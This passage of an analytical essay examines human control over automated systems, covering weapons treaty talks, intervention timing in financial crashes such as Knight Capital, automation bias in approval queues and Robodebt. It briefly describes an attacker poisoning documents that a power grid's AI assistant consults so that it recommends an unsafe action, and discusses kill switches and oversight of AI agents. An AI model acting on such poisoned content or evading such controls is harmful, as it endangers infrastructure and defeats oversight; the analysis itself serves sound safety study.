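A weapon should most obviously track its user's reasons, but citizens disagree with each other, so it is less clear whose reasons a governing system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as they are human, and they name legislators and policy-makers among the candidates. They think a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and possibly ignore a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. By the same logic, benefits software should follow the law on benefits rather than the views of a caseworker or even the minister. The comparison with cars works fairly well because a vote produces one set of instructions for the software and courts can settle what they mean.

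But people can reach a decision by vote without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose a panel of three may stop a claimant's payments only if the claimant had undeclared income and knew that it had to be declared. The first member believes both conditions were met and votes to stop the payments. The second believes there was income but that the claimant made an honest mistake. The third believes the claimant knew the rule but had no such income. So two of the three believe there was income, two believe the claimant knew the rule, and two vote to keep paying. Software could track the panel in some sense either by following the majority on each question of fact, which would stop the payments, or by following the majority's verdict, which would continue them. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma.

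Parties in a parliament can support the same law for different reasons. One may vote for a housing benefit to relieve poverty and another to keep landlords in business. Software can apply the law while those aims coincide, but when a case arises that the law didn't foresee, such as a tenant whose landlord is a relative, it has no single purpose to follow. One program would then resolve the problem the same way everywhere at once. Officials have always had this problem too, but a hundred of them would probably resolve it in several ways, and some of the results would reach the courts.

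The test of changed circumstances also applies to a governing system, which passes if a newly elected government with other priorities would get different decisions. Software trained to imitate past decisions might look perfectly obedient until the law changed, just as the classifier looked perfect until it was shown a husky in the snow. A system could pass this test and still be unjust. If a state closely tracks the majority's reasons, the majority can use it to persecute everyone else, as the commander used an indiscriminate weapon. Protection against that has to come from rights and courts.

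The tracing condition is harder to carry over to government. In a ministry, the minister answers to parliament and the engineers understand the software, which is the same split as in the air-defence battery. Under the British convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers answer even for the acts of officials they have never met. That settles who answers to parliament, but tracing also requires somebody who understands the system. A senior official with enough time, staff and authority could fill the role. This looks feasible for a system that administers one benefit, and it would be much better than a minister who signs whatever arrives.

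Tracing an outcome to a responsible person who understands it stops working when systems act on one another. Suppose the tax authority's software revises its income estimates, the benefits software then stops some payments, and the housing software starts eviction proceedings against the tenants who fall behind. Each program may have a responsible official who understands it, but none of them may understand how the eviction came about. If the head of government were answerable for all of it, every outcome could be traced to someone, but that person could understand very little of what happened. Tracing is even harder in a market, because nobody decided to deploy the market.

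Turnover in office causes a further problem. A pilot who doesn't trust the cockpit can refuse to take off, but a new minister takes over a ministry that already relies on the system. The people who could have checked the system before its first use may have left office ten years earlier. To meet the tracing condition, a state would have to repeat the check whenever the responsible person changes, and the newcomer would need a real option to refuse the system.

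### The weapons talks

Diplomats have spent more than ten years on the narrower problem of human control over weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add rules to the treaty through protocols, the latest of which dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). All 128 parties have to agree to a new protocol, so any one of them can block it.

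In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair developed a "rolling text" from one session to the next. By the December 2025 draft (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control" had replaced "meaningful human control". "Context-appropriate" lets the required amount of control vary with the weapon and setting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked whether control might be indirect and come before the weapon selects a target, which is the question Asaro and Roorda dispute.

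The chair also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move matters because a clause that only restates existing law gives armies no new duties.

On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair records that the text covers weapons according to what they can do, whatever their makers intended. Otherwise, a maker could avoid coverage by describing a weapon that selects its own targets as an aid to human gunners. The phrase had by then become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording, according to another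 United Nations transcript, but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

Turkey supported the text only on the understanding that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also read one paragraph as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. A state that adopted this reading could sign the text and change very little.

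The draft comes closer to the tracing condition in its provisions on responsibility. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a paragraph under which nobody can transfer responsibility to machines, and noted a reference to a chain of human command. It added that responsibility means little without meaningful control over the weapon. The tracing condition supports this point, because someone in a chain of command can be held responsible without ever having understood what they were commanding.

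The next dispute was over whether to start negotiating a treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of talks in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested thirty days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the convention's members to advance to negotiations. Løvold reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

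The vote overstates support for binding rules because it was for "an instrument", which could be voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and states will decide whether it is binding after the drafting is done. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Israel also opposed binding rules (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of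 the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Some observers and former military officials now want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Campaigners have done this before, with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties have many members, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could probably be stricter than one made within the convention, but it would probably not bind the armies best able to build such weapons.

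### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two largest military powers have also agreed that humans should control some military decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding to CNBC. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, by his account, both presidents want a human "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and do not want AI to be autonomous "for major military actions". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.

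The 2024 statement covers one decision and uses the stronger word, "control". Bessent's version covers far more, but requires only that people be "involved". An officer who approves a target after glancing at a screen for a few seconds is involved, and so is one who presses a button when a light comes on. Bessent also describes the agreement's scope inconsistently. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of one truck over another, but he also described the agreement as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without human involvement, which would leave out a small strike, and perhaps a thousand of them. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

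Even the stronger word doesn't cover the information behind a decision. A president may keep full control of the decision to launch while depending on software to report whether enemy missiles are coming. If the software reports an attack that isn't happening, a person still makes the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but bases it on a false report. This case would fail the tracking condition, which covers the facts that reach the decision-maker as well as the orders they give. Neither formula requires the person to understand the system they rely on, or to have enough time to doubt it.

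The texts from the weapons talks set a higher standard, since they include judgement as well as control and refer to a human chain of command. But they are not yet binding on anyone, and Turkey's statement shows how little a government may take them to require. The US–China understanding has the advantage that both presidents are said to support it, but either country would find it hard to check that the other was keeping to it, because satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether a person or a program chose the target.

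## When decisions outrun people: speed and the case of financial markets

Someone who doubts a system still needs time to correct it. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. All of this has to fit into the intervention window, which runs from the first detectable sign of a problem to the point after which nobody can undo its consequences. Intervention therefore works only if

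time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

Suppose a ministry's software wrongly cancels 2,000 benefit payments on Monday, and the money is due to reach claimants on Friday. An official notices on Tuesday, finds the faulty rule on Wednesday, and gets the minister's approval and restores the payments on Thursday, so no claimant loses anything. If the money were due on Wednesday, the same work would come too late. The software takes less than a second to decide in both cases, but the official can prevent the harm only by correcting the decisions before they take effect.

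The argument that speed alone will end human control needs four premises:

- People can correct a system by intervening only if they meet the timing condition.
- People and their institutions cannot respond faster than some minimum time.
- As governing systems speed up, the intervention window becomes shorter than that minimum.
- People have no other way to control such a system.

The timing condition is true by definition, but the other premises are empirical. Individuals clearly have a minimum response time. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues cite research in which a chess grandmaster took about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king was in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically react. Institutions take far longer, although they can save some time by authorising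 a duty officer to act alone.

The window shrinks for share orders, which take effect at once, but not for benefits that the ministry pays on Fridays. The claim that people have no other means of control is the most doubtful, because a simple counter could have stopped the line in Wiener's bottle factory with nobody watching.

Engineers already treat response time as something to measure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure, lists five criteria for judging whether a system is fit to use. One is the delay between detecting a failure and containing it.

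### An executive at one fiftieth of the pace

The physicist Anthony Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the rate of a rapidly growing company (*Control Inversion*, 2025). A company year feels to the executive like 365 / 50 = 7.3 days. During the executive's eight-hour working day, 400 hours pass at the company, or nearly 17 full days. In the ten minutes the executive takes to read a memo, more than eight hours pass. If the executive leaves at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday, the company has operated for more than four months in the executive's absence.

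Suppose a customer threatens to leave unless the company answers within two weeks. For the executive, that is 6.7 hours, which is enough time to answer during working hours only if the message arrives by mid-morning. So the executive can no longer approve ordinary contracts, calm angry customers or manage a crisis. If looking into a matter properly takes two of the executive's days, the answer will come too late for anything that becomes irreversible within 100 company days.

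The executive can still decide many other things, such as what business the company should be in, how much it may borrow, what its staff must never do and who should run each department. Physical projects also leave time to reconsider. A factory that takes five company years to build takes more than a month of the executive's life, long enough to visit the site several times and still cancel the project.

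Aguirre argues that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Speed affects some of these abilities more than others. The executive can still change the goals and set boundaries, but can override only decisions that take effect slowly. The executive can also still shut the company down, though perhaps months after the emergency began.

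How much the difference in speed matters depends on the staff. If the managers were loyal and competent, the executive could rely on occasional reports, much as a shareholder does. If they were not, they would have 100 company days to do as they liked before the executive responded. Aguirre's example also includes limits on how much information the executive can absorb and staff whose goals diverge from the executive's. Aguirre's wider case against controlling superintelligence relies on these differences as well as on speed.

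### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets are a good test of the argument because machines there have been faster than people for years. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an afternoon. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value. At its lowest, the index was almost 9 per cent below its opening level, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). Johnson and colleagues say the fall took just five minutes.

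The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index. A large investor was selling E-Minis through a trading program, and too few people wanted to buy. The selling then spread to the shares themselves.

According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, an automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds so that buyers and sellers could place new orders. Trading resumed three ticks higher (a tick is the smallest step by which the price can move), and over the next three minutes the price rose from 1056.75 to 1097, or nearly 4 per cent. Nobody had to decide to pause the market. Such pauses were also fairly routine, as the safeguard stopped trading in various CME contracts 77 times that year.

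Nobody had to understand the crash to stop it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a web page from the US regulator of futures markets, dates the preliminary findings to 18 May, the full findings to 30 September and the recommendations to 18 February 2011. It therefore took almost five months to explain a fall that lasted minutes. If a repair had been the only way to stop the crash, the timing condition could not have been met. A pause does not have to wait for an explanation, which is often the slowest part.

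The timing suggests that the pause helped the recovery, but one crash is not enough to prove it, since buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also did not protect everyone. It applied to only one contract, while individual shares went through a separate crisis, and the rebound did not help anyone who had already sold at the bottom.

### Knight Capital

Two years later Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its own software and had no such safeguard. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends orders to the exchanges, started buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), begins its account nine years earlier.

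The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg had also done this, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer had the counter to stop it.

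While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The fault cost Knight over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

People could not have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but the first sign of trouble came almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. At about 8:01, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before trading started. Someone had time to read the e-mails and call a technician, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

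Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one of the firm's accounts but could not tell their source. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and the heavy trading made the screen's figures late and inaccurate. The technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

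Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault, but they could have disconnected the router without understanding it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, an average of about $2.5 million for every second of the fault. At that rate, a simple automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

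Speed made the mistake expensive, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. The SEC said that without proper controls, fast trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### Price swings that end before anyone can react

Other market events do leave people no time to react. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden swings. A swing counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 swings, about a dozen per trading day, including a crash and a spike that each lasted 25 milliseconds and ended more than half a second before a chess grandmaster could have noticed.

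They also found that swings lasting more than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern common in markets, while shorter ones did not. They took this as a sign that people influence prices over periods longer than a second, but that machines alone set them over shorter periods.

Their explanation is that trading programs tend to act alike when they must act fast. In their model, each trader follows a strategy based on whether the last few price moves were up or down. If traders look back *m* moves, the market has 2^(*m*+1) strategies. With nine moves there are 1,024 strategies, so 500 traders would rarely share one. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple. If they look back only three moves, there are 16 strategies, or about 31 traders for each, and traders who share a strategy buy and sell together. Quadrupling the number of traders then quadruples the typical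 price swing, but would only roughly double it in an uncrowded market.

The data did not show who made each trade, and later work casts doubt on this explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that one order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the swings it studied. A single large order can move the price without many programs reacting to one another. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* attributes the crashes to the market's regulations instead.

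Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 such swings in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. These totals exaggerate the increase, because 444 of the 2021 swings occurred in American Airlines shares on one day, in a week when traders who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back. Henrichs and colleagues think the usual cause is a brief shortage of standing offers to buy or sell. When traders cancel their offers, they leave a gap between the remaining prices, and the next order moves the share price across it. Both human traders and machines can cause this.

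On any of these accounts, the swing is over before a person can respond, so the cause matters for prevention but not for the timing condition. Usually nobody tries to respond, and *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that many market participants have stopped tracking these events because they happen so often. Each swing affects a single share, and the market as a whole carries on. People who traded during the swing may still lose money, because the price often does not return to its earlier level. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40 per cent of the swings had fully reversed within the next 100 trades.

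### What regulators say about AI traders

Most of the programs in these episodes were fast but simple. An AI agent could also choose its own trading strategy, and financial regulators worry about such agents acting alike at least as much as they worry about their speed. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress, amplifying shocks. That October the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published guidance on how supervisors should track AI. The indicators it suggests include correlations between markets, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

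In early 2026 this was still mostly a worry about the future. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would endanger the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and that its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told the committee the Bank was testing for herding. By the end of June the Bank was researching "kill switches" for AI and calling for updated global rules, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

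In June the FSB returned to the subject and "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including agents, which firms were already using to detect fraud, serve customers and do back-office work (The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). It has since finalised 12 sound practices for financial firms. The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, described the drafts as practices that firms "can consider adopting", which is much weaker than the rule that Knight broke.

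A kill switch would have suited Knight, where one program was plainly malfunctioning, but it suits a herd less well. If a hundred agents all sell because they drew the same conclusion from the same news, none of them is malfunctioning. Switching them all off would stop the selling, but it would also remove traders who might have started buying a minute later. A short pause for the whole market, like the one in 2010, may work better because everyone can return with new orders, but the selling will resume if the agents reach the same conclusion again.

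### Limits set in advance

People can control things that move much faster than they do by setting limits beforehand and leaving the fast part to a machine. When a driver brakes hard on ice, anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second to stop the wheels from locking. No driver could do this by foot, and no driver needs to follow it as it happens. The driver still decides whether to stop, and has more control over the car than they would without the system.

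Circuit breakers, the automatic halts that exchanges use, work the same way. The designers of CME's pause had months to decide when it should trigger and how long it should last. Johnson and colleagues point out that financial markets have no real-time controller, so keeping them stable depends on choosing good rules. They also suggest adding traders whose strategies run against the most popular ones, which requires no halt. In their model, this makes extreme swings about ten times smaller.

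So the premise that people have no other means of control is false in general. The timing condition still applies, but on a slower timescale. People have to correct a bad limit before the damage it allows becomes irreversible, and how long they have depends on how the limit works. Suppose a program with Knight's fault stops whenever it has lost $2 million, which takes about 12 seconds at Knight's rate of loss. If a person has to restart it, the firm loses $2 million and then has time to investigate. If it restarts itself after five seconds, it could lose $2 million about 1,400 times in a normal trading day. An automatic restart makes sense for a panic, which may pass in a few seconds, but not for a fault, which will remain after the restart.

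People can also give themselves more time to intervene by making decisions take effect later. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that compulsory waits for authorisation would slow even a superintelligent system, and would slow fast systems proportionally more than slow ones. For example, if a project takes people 100 days and a machine one day, the machine is 100 times faster. If both must also wait ten days for a permit, the people need 110 days and the machine 11, so the machine is only ten times faster. The paper also argues that experiments in the physical world take months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Its evidence for the effect of delays comes from a simulation, and the delays help only if the system cannot bypass authorisation.

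### When limits set in advance are not enough

Limits work best against problems that somebody has foreseen. Knight's router had a safeguard that capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but it couldn't stop the router from sending reasonably priced orders over and over. In October 2011 the firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its systems kept using test data after trading began. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether it could stop mistaken orders from any source.

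Some dangerous actions break no rules. Thapa and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with documents that an electricity grid's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that looks normal but is unsafe, an operator under time pressure accepts it, and the strain spreads to neighbouring systems. A limit on prices or voltages may miss this because it guards against only one kind of fault. A limit on the total damage a system can do, such as a cap on the value of shares it may hold or the number of substations it may switch in an hour, requires much less foresight. It will sometimes stop a system that was doing the right thing, which is one reason people are tempted to set it too high.

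A halt also cannot undo what has already happened. When Knight stopped its router, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and the loss came from those. A missile that has hit the wrong building is a worse case. Sometimes the halt itself does harm. An exchange can close for the night without hurting anyone much, but a benefits ministry with no caseworkers left can't stop its software for long.

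Another problem is that rivals may gain by refusing to slow down. CME could pause the E-Mini for everyone because all the trading took place on its exchange, so no trader gained by refusing to stop. Left to themselves, traders pay a great deal to be slightly faster than each other. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable meant to save five milliseconds. No equivalent body can pause all states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that slowing very rapid, AI-driven progress would give institutions more time to react, but that regulation would probably need international agreement, because otherwise it could simply give an advantage to countries that ignored it. It also says credible commitments to slow down would be very hard to make, though AI might help.

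Pressure from rivals to act quickly is stronger for some military decisions than for others. A ten-minute human check could be fatal in missile defence, where the missile may arrive in five minutes, but it would make almost no difference before an invasion that takes weeks to prepare. A government that drops the check in both cases because "war is getting faster" has given up control of the invasion for no military benefit.

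Finally, the limits may go out of date faster than legislatures can revise them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers wrote it before AI agents were in wide use, on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so the earliest of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. By contrast, Anthropic repeated a test of an AI shopkeeper within about six months, and the newer version did substantially better in the company's own offices. The same system then gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

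Slow lawmaking is only part of the problem, since the EU chose to postpone those duties. Even a timely rule may not be enough. In November 2010, well before Knight's loss, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight had concluded from its own review that it complied.

A parliament could save time by letting an agency adjust the limits without a new law, as central banks already adjust interest rates. If the agency is still too slow, software could adjust them. But the software could loosen a limit a minute before the loss that the limit was meant to prevent, so somebody would still have to set limits on the adjustments.

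## Nominal control: people who approve without deciding

Many governments let software decide quickly but require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Whether this keeps people in control depends on what else that person can do. Nominal control is a formal right to decide or stop something, held by someone who lacks the time, information or standing to use it.

Suppose software at a benefits ministry proposes which claims to refuse, and an official must click "confirm" or "reject" for each refusal. To make a real decision, she needs time to read the file, and with 400 files in an eight-hour day she has 72 seconds for each. She needs information besides the software's recommendation, such as the doctor's letter, and enough competence to interpret it. She needs authority, so that her rejection stops the refusal. She also needs a tolerable alternative to confirming. If every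 rejection requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, and counts against her daily target, she will rarely reject one, even though she has the authority to.

How often an official approves the software's decisions is weak evidence of whether she is checking them. If the software is right 97 per cent of the time, a careful official would approve about 97 per cent of its decisions, and so might a careless one. A better test is to insert some wrong decisions on purpose and count how many the official stops.

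### Automation bias

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running commands, and users approved 97 per cent of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

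An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make that check the default, so the result supports its own product. The testers were also not risking their own code. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude submits for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants done, which may be why people still read them.

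Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can cause errors of omission, as when an official misses a problem because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, as when she confirms the software's refusal even though a doctor's letter contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

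Training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups failed to follow correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and no lives were at stake.

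Motivation also helps people catch an AI's mistakes, up to a point. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a small bonus and instant feedback raised how often people rejected faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent.

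A more accurate system can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people were worse at catching mistakes made by software that was always highly accurate than by software whose accuracy varied. Something similar may happen to whole organisations. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes, partly from expert interviews, that as agents prove useful, their operators review them less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

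Even an official whose attention never slips has a harder job as the software improves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong and she catches 13.6 per cent of them, or about three. If she also overturns one in a hundred of the 980 correct refusals, she adds about ten mistakes, and the ministry would have made fewer without her. A checker reduces the number of mistakes only if

catch rate × error rate > false-rejection rate × (1 − error rate).

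With these figures, she can overturn at most 0.28 per cent of the correct refusals before she adds more mistakes than she removes. If the software improves until only 2 refusals in 1,000 are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.03 per cent. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Someone wrongly refused may lose their home, while a wrongful payment costs the ministry a few hundred pounds, so it could be sensible to accept ten wrongful payments to prevent three wrongful refusals.

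### Green's case against requiring a human

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

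Green argues that people seldom manage the checks that these policies assume. A ministry can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who just clicks to approve them. Giving people real discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Explaining the software to its overseers doesn't reliably help, since explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

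If the checks don't work, requiring them may do harm, because an agency can then defend a bad tool by pointing to the person who supervises it. That person also takes the blame for the tool's mistakes. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

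Courts have relied on human oversight in the same way. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If the score can change sentences, the court needs to ask whether it is good enough for that.

Green would keep people involved rather than let the software run alone. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can actually do any checking the plan relies on. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

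One reply is that much of the evidence comes from people with little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did tasks like their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Thirteen studies are not many, but the pattern suggests that online workers predicting who will reoffend are a poor guide to how experienced caseworkers would behave.

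The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a randomised trial in American child protection. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 cases in which social workers had to decide, within minutes, which reported families to investigate. For a random group of families, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care. Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The workers did not simply investigate the families with high scores. The score seems to have left them more time to discuss what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because the trial had no group in which the algorithm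 decided alone.

Unlike the official with 400 files, these workers met in teams of about five, had information that the algorithm did not use, and were free to ignore the score. They also made the decision themselves, using the score as one piece of evidence, whereas the official checks a decision that software has already made. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports this distinction. Showing people a model's two best answers helped them when the model was right but did not significantly help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

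Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms therefore looks too strong for experts who have their own information and make their own decisions. It is more plausible for people who approve a long queue of finished decisions. Governments that adopt AI agents will have more of these queues, and Gardhouse and colleagues find the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

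### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used very simple software, and government ministers were among the people nominally in control of it. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The scheme averaged a person's yearly income and used the result to look for overpayments, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

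Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports everything correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and the department demands money back.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of about A$4,300 each.

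The first failure was in the information given to those approving and overseeing the scheme. The royal commission into the scheme found that the 2015 proposal was "apt to mislead" the cabinet committee that considered it, as the Goulburn Post reported. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the cabinet submission was being prepared (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* also reports that a second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible.

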